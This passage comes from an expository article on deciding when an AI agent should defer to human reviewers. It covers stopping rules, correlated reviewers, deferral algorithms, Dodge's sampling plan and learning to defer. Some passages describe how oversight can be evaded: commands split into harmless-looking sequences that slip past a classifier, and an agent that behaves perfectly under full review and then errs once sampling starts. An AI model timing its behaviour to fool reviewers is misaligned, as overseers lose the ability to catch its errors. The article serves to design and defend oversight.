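|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 2% | 0.5% | 150 |
| 80% | 120 | 2.5% | 0.6% | about 190 |
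| 13.6% | 20 | 15% | 1.4% | about 1,100 |

After 150 approvals from the least attentive reviewer, the estimated error rate falls only from 2% to 1.4%. A system that treated each approval as proof that the action was sound would estimate 0.5% and stop asking too soon.

These bounds are approximate. The 3 is rounded, and the exact bound in the last row is 14.5%. The formula assumes that the reviews are independent and that the detection rate is known and the same for every harmful action. If the true detection rate were between 70% and 90% rather than exactly 80%, the bound would be between 2.2% and 2.9%. The formula also assumes that someone rechecks each rejection, so that a sound action blocked by mistake doesn't count as an error.

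Taneja and Weber raise a harder problem, which is that the record shows how the agent performs with a reviewer present. If the log includes only approved actions that turned out well, and the reviewer was blocking the bad ones, the clean record is partly due to the reviewer. To estimate how often the agent would fail alone, the owner needs a log that counts each harmful action the reviewer blocked as an error by the agent.

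Their own gate counts consecutive approvals and returns to zero after a rejection. At a 2% tolerance, they expect it to take 965 approvals to complete a run of 149, assuming the agent fails exactly 2% of the time. An agent that failed 0.2% of the time would need about 174. Restarting the count also weakens the guarantee, because earlier rejections are discarded. An agent with a 3% failure rate would eventually complete a run of 149 by luck, after about 3,100 reviews on average. The beta-binomial estimate includes earlier rejections, and Taneja and Weber mention it as a possible replacement. For 13 of the 33 kinds of action, including software deployment and repository deletion, the gate always requires review, however long the record of approvals.

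### When to stop asking

Reviewing an action whose risk is below break-even can still be worthwhile, because the result may change how the system treats later cases. To separate this benefit from the damage a review prevents directly, suppose the coding agent has a slower reviewer who never makes a mistake and costs 2.5 per review. The break-even risk is again 0.5%, since 2.5 is 0.5% of the 500 lost to a harmful action. After 150 clean reviews, the expected damage that the next review prevents equals its cost.

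The expected value of one more sample is the expected loss on later decisions if the system fixes its policy now, minus the expected loss if it sees one more result first. Here the policy is either to review all the remaining decisions or to allow them all. Let $M$ be the number still to come. After 150 or more clean reviews, another clean result changes nothing, since the agent was going to allow the rest anyway. An error might change the policy. The net value of the next review is therefore

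$$\underbrace{500\,p - 2.5}_{\text{this decision}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\,M\,(500\,p' - 2.5)}_{\text{later decisions}}, \qquad p=\frac{1}{50+n}, \quad p'=\frac{2}{51+n},$$

where $p'$ is the estimate after an error, and the second term counts as zero once $p'$ falls below 0.5%. With 150 clean reviews done and 1,000 decisions to come, the first term is zero. There is a 0.5% chance that the next review finds an error. The estimate would then rise to 1%, and reviewing the remaining decisions would save about 2,475. The second term is worth about 12, so the agent should keep asking.

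The resulting stopping rule is to ask until the sum of the two terms is no longer positive. The middle column of the table shows where that happens if every review is clean.

| Similar decisions still to come | Stop after, looking one review ahead | Stop at the latest after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 206 | about 680 |
| 1,000 | 298 | about 1,030 |
| 10,000 | 342 | about 1,420 |

Even this rule stops reviews too early. After 350 clean reviews, with 10,000 decisions to come, a single error would raise the agent's estimated error rate from 0.25% to just under 0.5%. That isn't enough to change the policy, so the rule stops. But a batch of 100 reviews could find two or more errors, which would change it. The batch costs 250 and prevents 125 of expected damage. The chance of discovering that the class needs review is worth about another 294, which leaves the agent about 169 better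 off.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a general version of this for programs that run simulations before choosing a move. Whenever a rule that looks one sample ahead favours another sample, the best possible rule does too. But the best rule may also keep sampling when the one-step rule would stop, because it often takes several samples to change a decision. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) offers a practical method for experiments that are worth little until someone repeats them. The method is to calculate the total value of $k$ repetitions and choose the $k$ with the highest average value per repetition. An agent could plan batches of reviews the same way.

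The value of reviews need not fall steadily from the start. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this observation to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz, who showed that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. The 2024 paper also shows that this exception to steadily falling value disappears under a different measure of information. But the owner's burden depends on the number of reviews, and the exception holds when information is measured that way.

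There is a limit in the other direction. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), which concerns people searching a collection for relevant documents, notes that stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would cost more than it is worth. For the coding agent, perfect information means learning the exact error rate. Averaged over its beliefs, this would save

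$$\frac{500 \times 0.995^{\,50+n}}{50+n}$$

on each remaining decision. When the saving on all $M$ decisions is less than the net cost of one review, the agent should stop, which gives the last column of the table. The best stopping point lies somewhere between the two columns. That is a wide range, but even its lower end is well past 150 if many similar decisions remain. All these figures assume that the error rate stays the same.

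### Which decisions count as similar

The model also assumes that every decision in the class carries the same risk. Suppose 99% of the agent's file deletions remove temporary files and never do harm. The other 1% affect storage that several teams share, and 40% of those are harmful. The class has an error rate of 0.4%, just below the break-even risk, so there is a 55% chance that 150 reviews in a row will be clean.

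Reviewing only the deletions on shared storage works much better than choosing one policy for all deletions based on the average. Over 10,000 deletions, allowing everything leads to about 40 harmful actions and a loss of 20,000, while sending everything to the careful reviewer costs 25,000. Sending only the 100 deletions on shared storage costs 250 and stops all the harm.

A clean record for the whole class is very weak evidence about the dangerous part. Among 150 deletions, only one or two would normally involve shared storage. Drug regulators apply the rule of three to subgroups such as older patients as well as to everyone in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule is too inaccurate to use with two clean cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78%. The agent would need to review about 15,000 random deletions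 to collect 150 cases from shared storage, but only 150 if it can recognise shared storage from the file path.

People often group actions too broadly. Some Claude Code users save a rule that allows every command beginning with "python", which Anthropic describes as essentially equivalent to allowing any command, since a Python program can do almost anything. A user who saves this rule after approving harmless test scripts has also allowed a script that deletes a database. In Taneja and Weber's trial of their gate, 145 of 170 decisions fell into one general category for shell commands.

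Classifying one command at a time can also miss harm that arises from a sequence. An agent can use three ordinary-looking commands to download a script, make it executable and run it. Taneja and Weber tested their classifier on three such sequences, and it recognised none of them as running code from the internet. Even if many reviews found no problem with the separate commands, they would not show whether the sequence is safe.

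Grouping too narrowly wastes questions. If the agent sorted its deletions into 50 folders and learned about each one from scratch, it would need 7,500 clean reviews to bring every estimate to 0.5%. Dividing 150 reviews equally among the folders would give each one three, which would only lower its estimate from 2% to about 1.9%, too little to change anything. Starting with the few busiest folders would be better. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) similarly find that an experimenter who has to pick the best of many identical-looking options on a limited budget often does better to ignore some completely than to test them all equally.

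Testing many small groups separately also leads to more false reassurance. Taneja and Weber calculate that an owner who tests 100 groups this way at 95% confidence should expect to release about five of them wrongly in the worst case, where every group's true failure rate is right at the limit. Pooling evidence across related groups would reduce the number of reviews but hide any differences between the groups.

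An owner can also use experts' verdicts to decide how widely to release the system. The method in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' grades of pilot answers to test several candidate rules for releasing answers without review. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one expected to release the most answers. The owner sets a maximum error rate for released answers and a maximum probability of choosing a rule that exceeds it. Testing more rules creates more chances to pass a bad one, and the method accounts for this by testing them all together. It also judges each rule on grades for the answers that rule would release, which avoids judging it on an easier mix of cases. The guarantee covers the average over released answers, so a rare, dangerous subtype could still go unnoticed.

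Even within a sensible group, cases that arrive together tend to resemble each other. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual adjustment. If $b$ cases come from each cluster and the correlation between them is $\rho$, a study needs

$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

times as many cases. For brucellosis in cattle, with 20 animals from each herd and a correlation of 0.09, this raises the sample from 545 to 1,477. Suppose the 150 clean reviews came from 15 projects, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1. They would be worth about 79 independent reviews, and the upper bound would be about 3.8% instead of 2%. The adjustment is only rough for a record with no errors in it, but it shows why a long run of approvals from a single afternoon is weaker evidence than the same number from many projects.

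### A second reviewer of the same case

An owner who distrusts one reviewer can add another. If two people each catch 80% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. But people and models often make the same mistakes, because the same cases are hard for both. The effective number of independent reviewers is $b$ divided by the factor above, where $b$ is now the number of reviewers and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

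Most of the measurements come from panels of language models that judge other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

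*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten judges at 3.51 effective votes, even when all ten agree. A unanimous verdict therefore deserves much less confidence than it seems to. Choosing more varied judges helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But 0.34 is still high, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

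Anthropic's study allows a similar comparison between people and software, since the company's automatic classifier reviewed the same commands as the testers. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped six of those 116, or about 5%, though they stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier's would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, detection would have reached 90.5%.

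Correlation between reviewers' misses matters most when a decision depends on several approvals. The action in the previous section had a 50% risk of harm, and the agent should block it even if the 80% reviewer approves. Two independent approvals wouldn't change that decision, but three would, because only 0.8% of harmful actions would get past all three reviewers. Consulting them would reduce the expected loss by about 6.6 and cost at most 3. If the reviewers' misses instead had a correlation of 0.39 and followed a beta-binomial pattern, about 6.6% of harmful actions would get past all three. The action would still carry a 7% risk after three approvals, so the agent should block it without asking anyone.

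## Why some review has to continue after the system has learned

Under the stopping rule in the previous section, a coding agent stops asking about a kind of action once clean reviews have lowered its estimate of the risk far enough. From then on nobody checks those actions, and because of selective feedback, the estimate stays the same whether it is right or wrong.

An agent that underestimates risk may stop asking for review and never correct the error, whereas one that overestimates it keeps asking, and later reviews usually bring the estimate down. Suppose 5% of the agent's deletions are harmful, but its initial estimate is 2%, held loosely enough that 15 clean reviews would lower it to the break-even risk of 0.5%. The chance that the first 15 reviews are all clean is 46%. If the agent then stopped asking, it would lose an average of 25 on every later deletion, compared with only 2.5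 for a careful review.

Saketos and colleagues produced this failure in simulations of a language model that passes doubtful queries to experts. They tested a greedy rule, which relies on the average accuracy of the answers reviewed so far. In 100 runs that used the same set of maths problems and differed only by chance, the rule sent between 15% and 31% of queries to experts. Counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1, the rule's excess loss over the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that sent fewer queries to experts generally had larger excess losses, with a correlation between −0.85 and −0.95 for every combination of model and dataset.

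### How KL-PBD decides when to ask

The same paper proposes an algorithm called KL-PBD (the last three letters stand for "pessimistic Bellman deferral"), which treats a lack of evidence as a reason to ask. In the tests it works as follows:

1. The language model answers a question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer, and the number of times it appears sets the confidence level.
2. For each level, the system works out the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the expert reviews completed so far. If there are none, it assumes an accuracy of zero.
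3. It calculates the marginal cost of deferral, which is the price of an expert's answer plus the expected increase in future costs from having one more query in the queue.
4. If the expected cost of a wrong answer, at the pessimistic accuracy, is higher than the marginal cost, the system defers the query. Otherwise the model's answer goes out.
5. When an expert finishes a query, the system learns whether the model was right and updates the estimate for that level. Queries still waiting in the queue don't count yet.

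The pessimistic accuracy in step 2 is the smallest $\ell$ for which

$$N\left[a\log\frac{a}{\ell} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-\ell}\right] \le \log T + \log\log T.$$

Here $N$ is the number of completed reviews at that confidence level, $a$ is the share of reviewed answers that were correct, and $T$ is the planned number of queries. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true accuracy of $\ell$ would explain an observed accuracy of $a$. As $N$ grows, $\ell$ must move closer to $a$.

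Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, asking an expert carries a penalty of 0.25, and an expert is always available. The model's answer should then stand if its accuracy is above 75%. A greedy rule could accept a confidence level after a single correct answer. With 100,000 queries planned, KL-PBD needs many more reviews, especially if the accuracy is close to 75%.

| Accuracy at this level | Reviews before answers go out unchecked | Extra cost of each unneeded review | Total extra cost |
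|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 90% | 193 | 0.15 | 29 |
| 80% | about 2,000 | 0.05 | about 100 |
| 76% | about 52,000 | 0.01 | about 520 |

In the main tests, a query arrived every round, but the experts could finish one in only 35% of rounds, and each waiting query added a penalty of 0.03 per round. Under these conditions, even a policy given every accuracy would never defer an answer with more than a 69% chance of being right. That threshold drops as the queue grows, and once eight queries are waiting, the system cannot defer any more queries.

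### What the regret bounds mean

Regret is the expected extra cost of having to learn the accuracies, compared with a policy that knows them from the start. Saketos and colleagues prove two upper bounds on it for KL-PBD. With $K$ confidence levels, and with every accuracy at least $\gamma$ away from the thresholds that matter, regret grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}.$$

Logarithmic growth is slow. In the simple case above, planning for a million queries instead of 100,000 raises the number of reviews at the 90% level from 193 to 227.

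If a level's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to a threshold, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, so four times as many queries lead to about twice the regret. The average regret per query still falls towards zero. Total regret cannot grow faster because a wrong decision adds very little regret when a level is very hard to classify. A level with 75.1% accuracy would remain unresolved after 100,000 queries, but deferring all of them would add only about 100 to total regret compared with accepting them.

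The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better. Except in special cases, any algorithm that performs well for every possible set of accuracies must have regret that grows at least logarithmically. Part of that regret comes from reviewing answers that were good enough to accept, since an algorithm can't otherwise rule out that they are bad. A longer run therefore requires more of these reviews, though they make up a smaller share of all queries.

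### Tests on maths and medical questions

The researchers tested the algorithm on questions from GSM8K (school maths), NuminaMath (harder maths) and MedMCQA (medical exams). The datasets' answer keys supplied the correct answers, so no experts took part. The table shows average regret after 100,000 queries for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A regret of 100 is as bad as 100 extra wrong answers.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
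|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ (accepts answers on less evidence) | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Greedy rule | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treat the model's agreement score as its accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learn the accuracies but ignore the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On MedMCQA, the model's agreement with itself was a weak indicator of whether it was right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were correct only 79% of the time. A rule that used the agreement score without correcting it therefore made the same mistakes throughout the run, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of queries.

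On NuminaMath, where the confidence score was informative, a rule that did no learning beat KL-PBD. After 200,000 queries its regret was still lower, at 465 compared with 545, though the gap was narrowing. KL-PBD uses many reviews to rule out possibilities that turn out to be false, so an owner with a reliable confidence score may have to wait a long time to benefit from it. KL-PBD+ reduces this waste and had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the theorems discussed above are for KL-PBD.

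Higher penalties for requesting review also slow down learning. In another set of simulations, where the penalty for a wrong answer was 2, raising the penalty for asking an expert from 0 to 1 increased KL-PBD's regret from 72 to 432. When the penalty for asking was 3, regret was zero because no answer was worth deferring and there was nothing to learn.

The guarantees assume that experts are always right. If experts confirmed one wrong answer in five, a level with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to be 76% accurate. In the simple case above, that level would wrongly pass the 75% threshold, and more reviews by the same experts would only increase the system's statistical confidence in the wrong figure.

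The model also assumes that the accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once the pessimistic estimate is above the threshold for an empty queue, KL-PBD accepts every answer at that level and collects almost no further evidence about it. That is sensible if the accuracy is fixed, but if a new model version later halves it, the system has no way to detect the drop.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

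Some wrong answers are acceptable in KL-PBD because each one carries a fixed penalty and the average penalty falls. A good average does little to make up for an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a database. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid such mistakes from the start. At each step, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding it for the whole run is the product of these probabilities.

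The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The agent's chance of catastrophe over the whole run therefore approaches the mentor's, which is a much stronger result than a low average error rate. Because the agent is only about as safe as its mentor, they suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent at all if nobody can be found who is almost always safe.

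The guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalization. Copying what the mentor did in a similar case must be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the present one. In symbols, if $\mu(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $y$ in case $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's choice, then

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. The greater the distance between two cases, the less reliable the borrowed answer may be. File paths show how this can go wrong. The path to a temporary folder and the path to shared storage may differ by one word, and a measure based on spelling would call them close although a deletion is harmless in one and disastrous in the other. Cases need to be described in a way that puts those two far apart.

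The researchers prove that similarity alone is not enough. Without further restrictions, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections and sets the safe action separately for each, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. With more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate over a long run.

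Avoiding this result requires the mentor to choose by a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then queries the mentor about some cases at random, which limits how often its action differs from the mentor's. It also queries the mentor when a case is too different from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is considering, which limits the damage from a wrong choice.

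The number of questions grows, apart from some other factors, as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of numerical features that describe a case. This is slower than $T$, but only slightly when $n$ is large. Over a million steps, the algorithm asks at random in 10% of cases if one feature is enough, and in 72% if there are ten. With ten features, getting the random share down to 10% would take a run of $10^{42}$ steps. The result shows that an agent can in principle avoid irreversible mistakes while asking less, but it does not give a practical rate of asking for most real systems.

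The algorithm also keeps asking random questions until the end of the run. The rate is lower for longer planned runs, but the algorithm never reduces it partway through in response to good results.

In that model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to an agent that also has to do useful work, in a world where each action affects what happens next. For example, the agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without help it can't tell which is which. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average shortfall in reward approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking.

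Some earlier theories measure an agent's shortfall against the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent that has already ruined everything can score perfectly. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor from the same position and compares everything they earn afterwards. It also allows an unlimited number of possible situations, whereas the two closest earlier results assumed a finite number, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

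### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories faced a simpler version of the problem long before language models. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for production lines that combines full inspection with sampling. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the rules:

1. Inspect every item until $i$ items in a row are good.
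2. Then inspect only a fraction $f$ of the items, chosen without bias. As soon as one is defective, return to full inspection.

The same plan could be used to review an AI agent's decisions, and it doesn't require confidence levels or a starting estimate of the error rate. The sample has to be unbiased, so the agent cannot fill it with the cases it finds most doubtful.

The average inspection rate follows from the lengths of the two phases. Let $p$ be the error rate and $q = 1-p$. To get $i$ good items in a row, an inspector needs a run of $i-1$ and then one more item. With probability $p$ that item is defective and the count starts again. The average length of full inspection, $u_i$, therefore satisfies

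$$u_i = u_{i-1} + 1 + p\,u_i, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u_i = \frac{1-q^i}{p\,q^i}.$$

During sampling, the inspector checks $1/p$ items on average before finding a defect. Since only a fraction $f$ of the items are in the sample, this phase covers $1/(fp)$ items in all. Dividing the number inspected by the total number of items gives the average inspection rate:

$$A = \frac{u_i + 1/p}{u_i + 1/(fp)} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,q^i}.$$

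If reviewers correct every error they inspect, the share of decisions that are errors and get through is $p(1-A)$.

With $i = 50$ and $f = 10\%$, an agent with a 2% error rate spends an average of 87 decisions under full review and then 500 under sampling. People review about 23% of its decisions, and 1.5% of all its decisions are errors that get through. At a 5% error rate, full review lasts for 240 decisions on average and sampling for 200. The review rate rises to about 59%, but the errors that get through rise only to 2.0% of all decisions.

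That share never gets much higher, peaking at about 2.2% when the agent's error rate is about 4%. A worse agent spends so much time under full review that fewer of its errors get through. Dodge called the peak the average outgoing quality limit. These figures are long-run averages, and in simulations by Mayureesawan the formulas were very accurate for runs of at least 2,000 items.

Dodge's plan limits the share of errors but doesn't minimise their cost. In the running example, having the careful reviewer check every decision of an agent with a 2% error rate costs 2.5 per decision. Under Dodge's plan, reviews cost about 0.6 per decision, but the errors that get through cost about 7.7. To keep those errors below 0.5% of decisions at any stable error rate, the owner would have to require about 220 clean reviews in a row instead of 50.

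A single error restores full review, which can be disruptive. In 1951, Dodge and Torrey therefore proposed a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. This version gives weaker protection against a sudden drop in quality, so they also designed one that requires inspecting the next four items after a defect.

Decrouez and Robinson report in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans* that Australia's agriculture department still applies the plan to cargo and other arrivals that it considers a low biosecurity risk. They warn against taking the observed share of defects as an estimate of the true rate, because the results determine when inspection stops. For example, an owner might calculate an agent's error rate when the first phase of full review ends. If the true rate is 2% and the phase ends after 50 clean decisions in a row,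 there is a 36% chance that the first 50 decisions are all clean and the calculated rate is zero. The calculated rate averages about 1.5%.

### When the reviewer misses errors

Decrouez and Robinson assume that inspectors notice every defect, though they say this is unlikely in practice. A missed error counts towards the run of clean decisions, so full review ends too soon. If inspectors detect a share $H$ of errors, the plan responds to the apparent error rate $pH$. The rate of uncaught errors is then $p(1 - AH)$, with $A$ recalculated for $pH$.

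| Agent's error rate | Review rate, perfect reviewer | Errors passed, perfect reviewer | Errors passed, 80% detection | Errors passed, 13.6% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 9.8% |

With the least attentive reviewer, the plan adds little review when the agent gets worse. At a 10% error rate, it sends 18% of decisions to review instead of 96%, and almost every error goes uncaught. Even when the reviewer detects 80% of errors, the 2.2% limit no longer holds.

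False rejections have the opposite effect. If every rejection restores full review, the hypothetical reviewer from the first section has to check 76% of the decisions made by an agent with a 2% error rate. If someone rechecks the rejections first, the reviewer has to check 20%.

### When the error rate changes

The formulas for Dodge's plan also assume statistical control, which means that every item has the same chance of being defective and one item's condition gives no information about another's (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, 1959). An AI agent can easily violate this assumption, for example when its developer releases a new version or its users start giving it a different kind of work.

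Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without this assumption, though a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as

$$\frac{1-f}{1+if},$$

which is 15% for $i = 50$ and $f = 10\%$. To reach this limit, an agent would have to make 50 perfect decisions under full review and then get everything wrong as soon as sampling began. On average, the reviewer would catch the tenth error, so nine errors would get through in every 60 decisions. In 1965 White compared this to an "evil demon" outwitting the inspector, and critics have called the conditions unrealistic. Still, an owner can make them harder to meet by not letting the agent observe which phase it is in.

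A more ordinary danger is a single jump from a good error rate to a bad one during sampling. Each error has a chance $f$ of being in the sample, so the average number that get through before a reviewer catches one is

$$\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

With a 10% sample, an average of nine errors get through before review catches one, whether the new error rate is 5% or 50%. A higher error rate only makes them happen sooner. If the reviewer detects 80% of the errors in the sample, the average rises to 11.5, and at 13.6% detection it is about 73. In 1964 Hillier proposed a related measure, the most errors that a jump in the error rate could add, on average, beyond what the normal limit allows over the same stretch. For $i = 50$ and $f = 10\%$ with a perfect reviewer, it is about eight.

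Dodge suggested choosing $f$, the fraction of decisions sampled, according to how quickly the sample should reveal a jump in the error rate. If the rate jumps to $p$, the probability of catching no errors in $L$ decisions is $(1-fp)^L$. When $f$ and $p$ are both 10%, it takes about 300 decisions to be 95% sure of catching an error. In one version by Derman and colleagues, an inspector who finds a defective item also goes back and checks the rest of its block. With an AI agent, this helps only if the other actions in the block are still pending or reversible.

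How much sampling is worthwhile depends on how often the agent changes for the worse. Let $D$ be the damage from an error, $k$ the cost of a review and $G$ the average number of decisions between such changes. Suppose that reviewers never miss an error in the sample, and that the first one they catch leads to a repair. Sampling then costs $kf$ per decision, and the errors that get through after a change cost $D(1-f)/(fG)$ per decision. The sum is lowest at

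$$f = \sqrt{\frac{D}{kG}}.$$

With damage of 500 and reviews at 2.5 each, the best sample is about 4.5% of decisions if the agent deteriorates once every 100,000 decisions, and 1.4% if it deteriorates once every million. The calculation leaves out errors that occur at the normal rate, and an owner can only guess $G$. But because of the square root, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the sample size only by a factor of two.

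When a developer announces a new model version, the owner can return to full review on the day it arrives instead of waiting for an error to show up in the sample. Random sampling is still necessary for changes that nobody announces, such as a shift in what users ask the agent to do.

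## Learned rules for choosing which cases a human sees

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's decisions shows when the agent has got worse, but it is a poor way to stop errors. If people review a random 10% of decisions, about 90% of the errors go through. To catch more errors with the same amount of review, a system has to pick the cases where a person is most likely to help.

### Chow's rule

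The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The system estimates the probability that its answer is right and sends the case to a person if the estimate is below the threshold. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best such rule for pattern recognition. Papers in this field call a case "rejected" when the system declines to decide it, not when a reviewer rejects an action.

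Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case on costs $c$. The general form of the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) is to pass the case on when the expected loss from answering is at least $c$. If every error is equally bad, this becomes

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) \ge c,$$

where $x$ is what the system knows about the case and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a yes-or-no question with $c = 0.2$. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise passes the case on. If $c$ were above 0.5 it would never pass anything on, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

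Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. Each case the system keeps adds its probability of being wrong to the expected number of errors, so an owner with exact probabilities could predict the errors left unreviewed at every review rate without knowing any of the right answers.

### Where the human improves on the AI

Chow's rule uses the same $c$ for every case, as if the reviewer were equally good at all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this ignores the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. Their example is melanoma-detection software that is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but the doctor may be even worse at them.

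An invented example shows how much the choice of cases can matter. The software is right on 70% of 100 unpigmented cases and 85% of 100 ordinary ones. The doctor is right on 60% of the unpigmented cases and 99% of the ordinary ones, but has time for only 100 cases. The software alone makes 45 errors. Giving the doctor the unpigmented cases, where the software is least confident, raises the total to 55, while giving her the ordinary cases lowers it to 31.

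Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. It trains the system to reduce the errors of the human and the AI together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective in a form that, with a fixed cost for asking, becomes

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{1}[m\neq y] + c\big)\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big].$$

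Here $y$ is now the correct answer, $m$ is the human's answer, and the classifier $h$ produces the AI's answer, $h(x)$. The rejector $r$ assigns each case to the AI ($r(x)=0$) or the human ($r(x)=1$). The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the penalty for asking, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Only one of the two terms applies to each case. If the AI answers, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If the human answers, the loss is $c$, plus 1 if the human is wrong.

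The loss $L$ is lowest when the AI gives its most probable answer and the system defers whenever

$$P(m = y \mid x) - c \;\ge\; \max_{y'} P(y' \mid x).$$

A case should go to the human only if the human's probability of being right exceeds the AI's by at least the cost of asking. With $c = 0.05$, the doctor should get the ordinary cases, since 0.94 is more than 0.85, but not the unpigmented ones, since 0.55 is less than 0.70. If the human never errs, the condition becomes Chow's rule again. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent whenever the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

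They tested the idea on predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, using the COMPAS dataset, and on predicting serious illness from health insurance records. In each test, a second model with information the first lacked stood in for the human. On COMPAS, that information was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, and the second model's error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the first.

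In the most demanding version, the researchers reversed 30% of this simulated judge's decisions about younger defendants, which made the judge less accurate overall than the model. At every deferral rate, learning to defer was still more accurate than a rule based on the model's confidence. Roughly the first 40% of deferrals improved accuracy, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the judge alone. The trained system did this by deferring more often on older defendants, about whom the judge was reliable. No real judge knows in advance who will commit a violent offence, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen in courts.

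### Training with a substitute loss

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. The objective above counts mistakes, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no answers, so the count stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore train with a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise.

A poor substitute loss can lead to the wrong rule. When Mozannar and Sontag applied their version of Madras and colleagues' loss to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer to the human. The classifier's training loss kept falling towards zero while the loss from the human's answers stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse.

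A substitute is consistent if minimising it also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives every answer a score, $g_y$, and gives deferral a score, $g_\perp$. The loss on one case is

$$-\log\frac{e^{g_y}}{S} \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{S},$$

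where $y$ is the correct answer and $S$ is the sum of $e^g$ over all the scores, including the one for deferral. The first term rewards a high score for the correct answer. The second also rewards a high score for deferral, but only on cases that the human got right.

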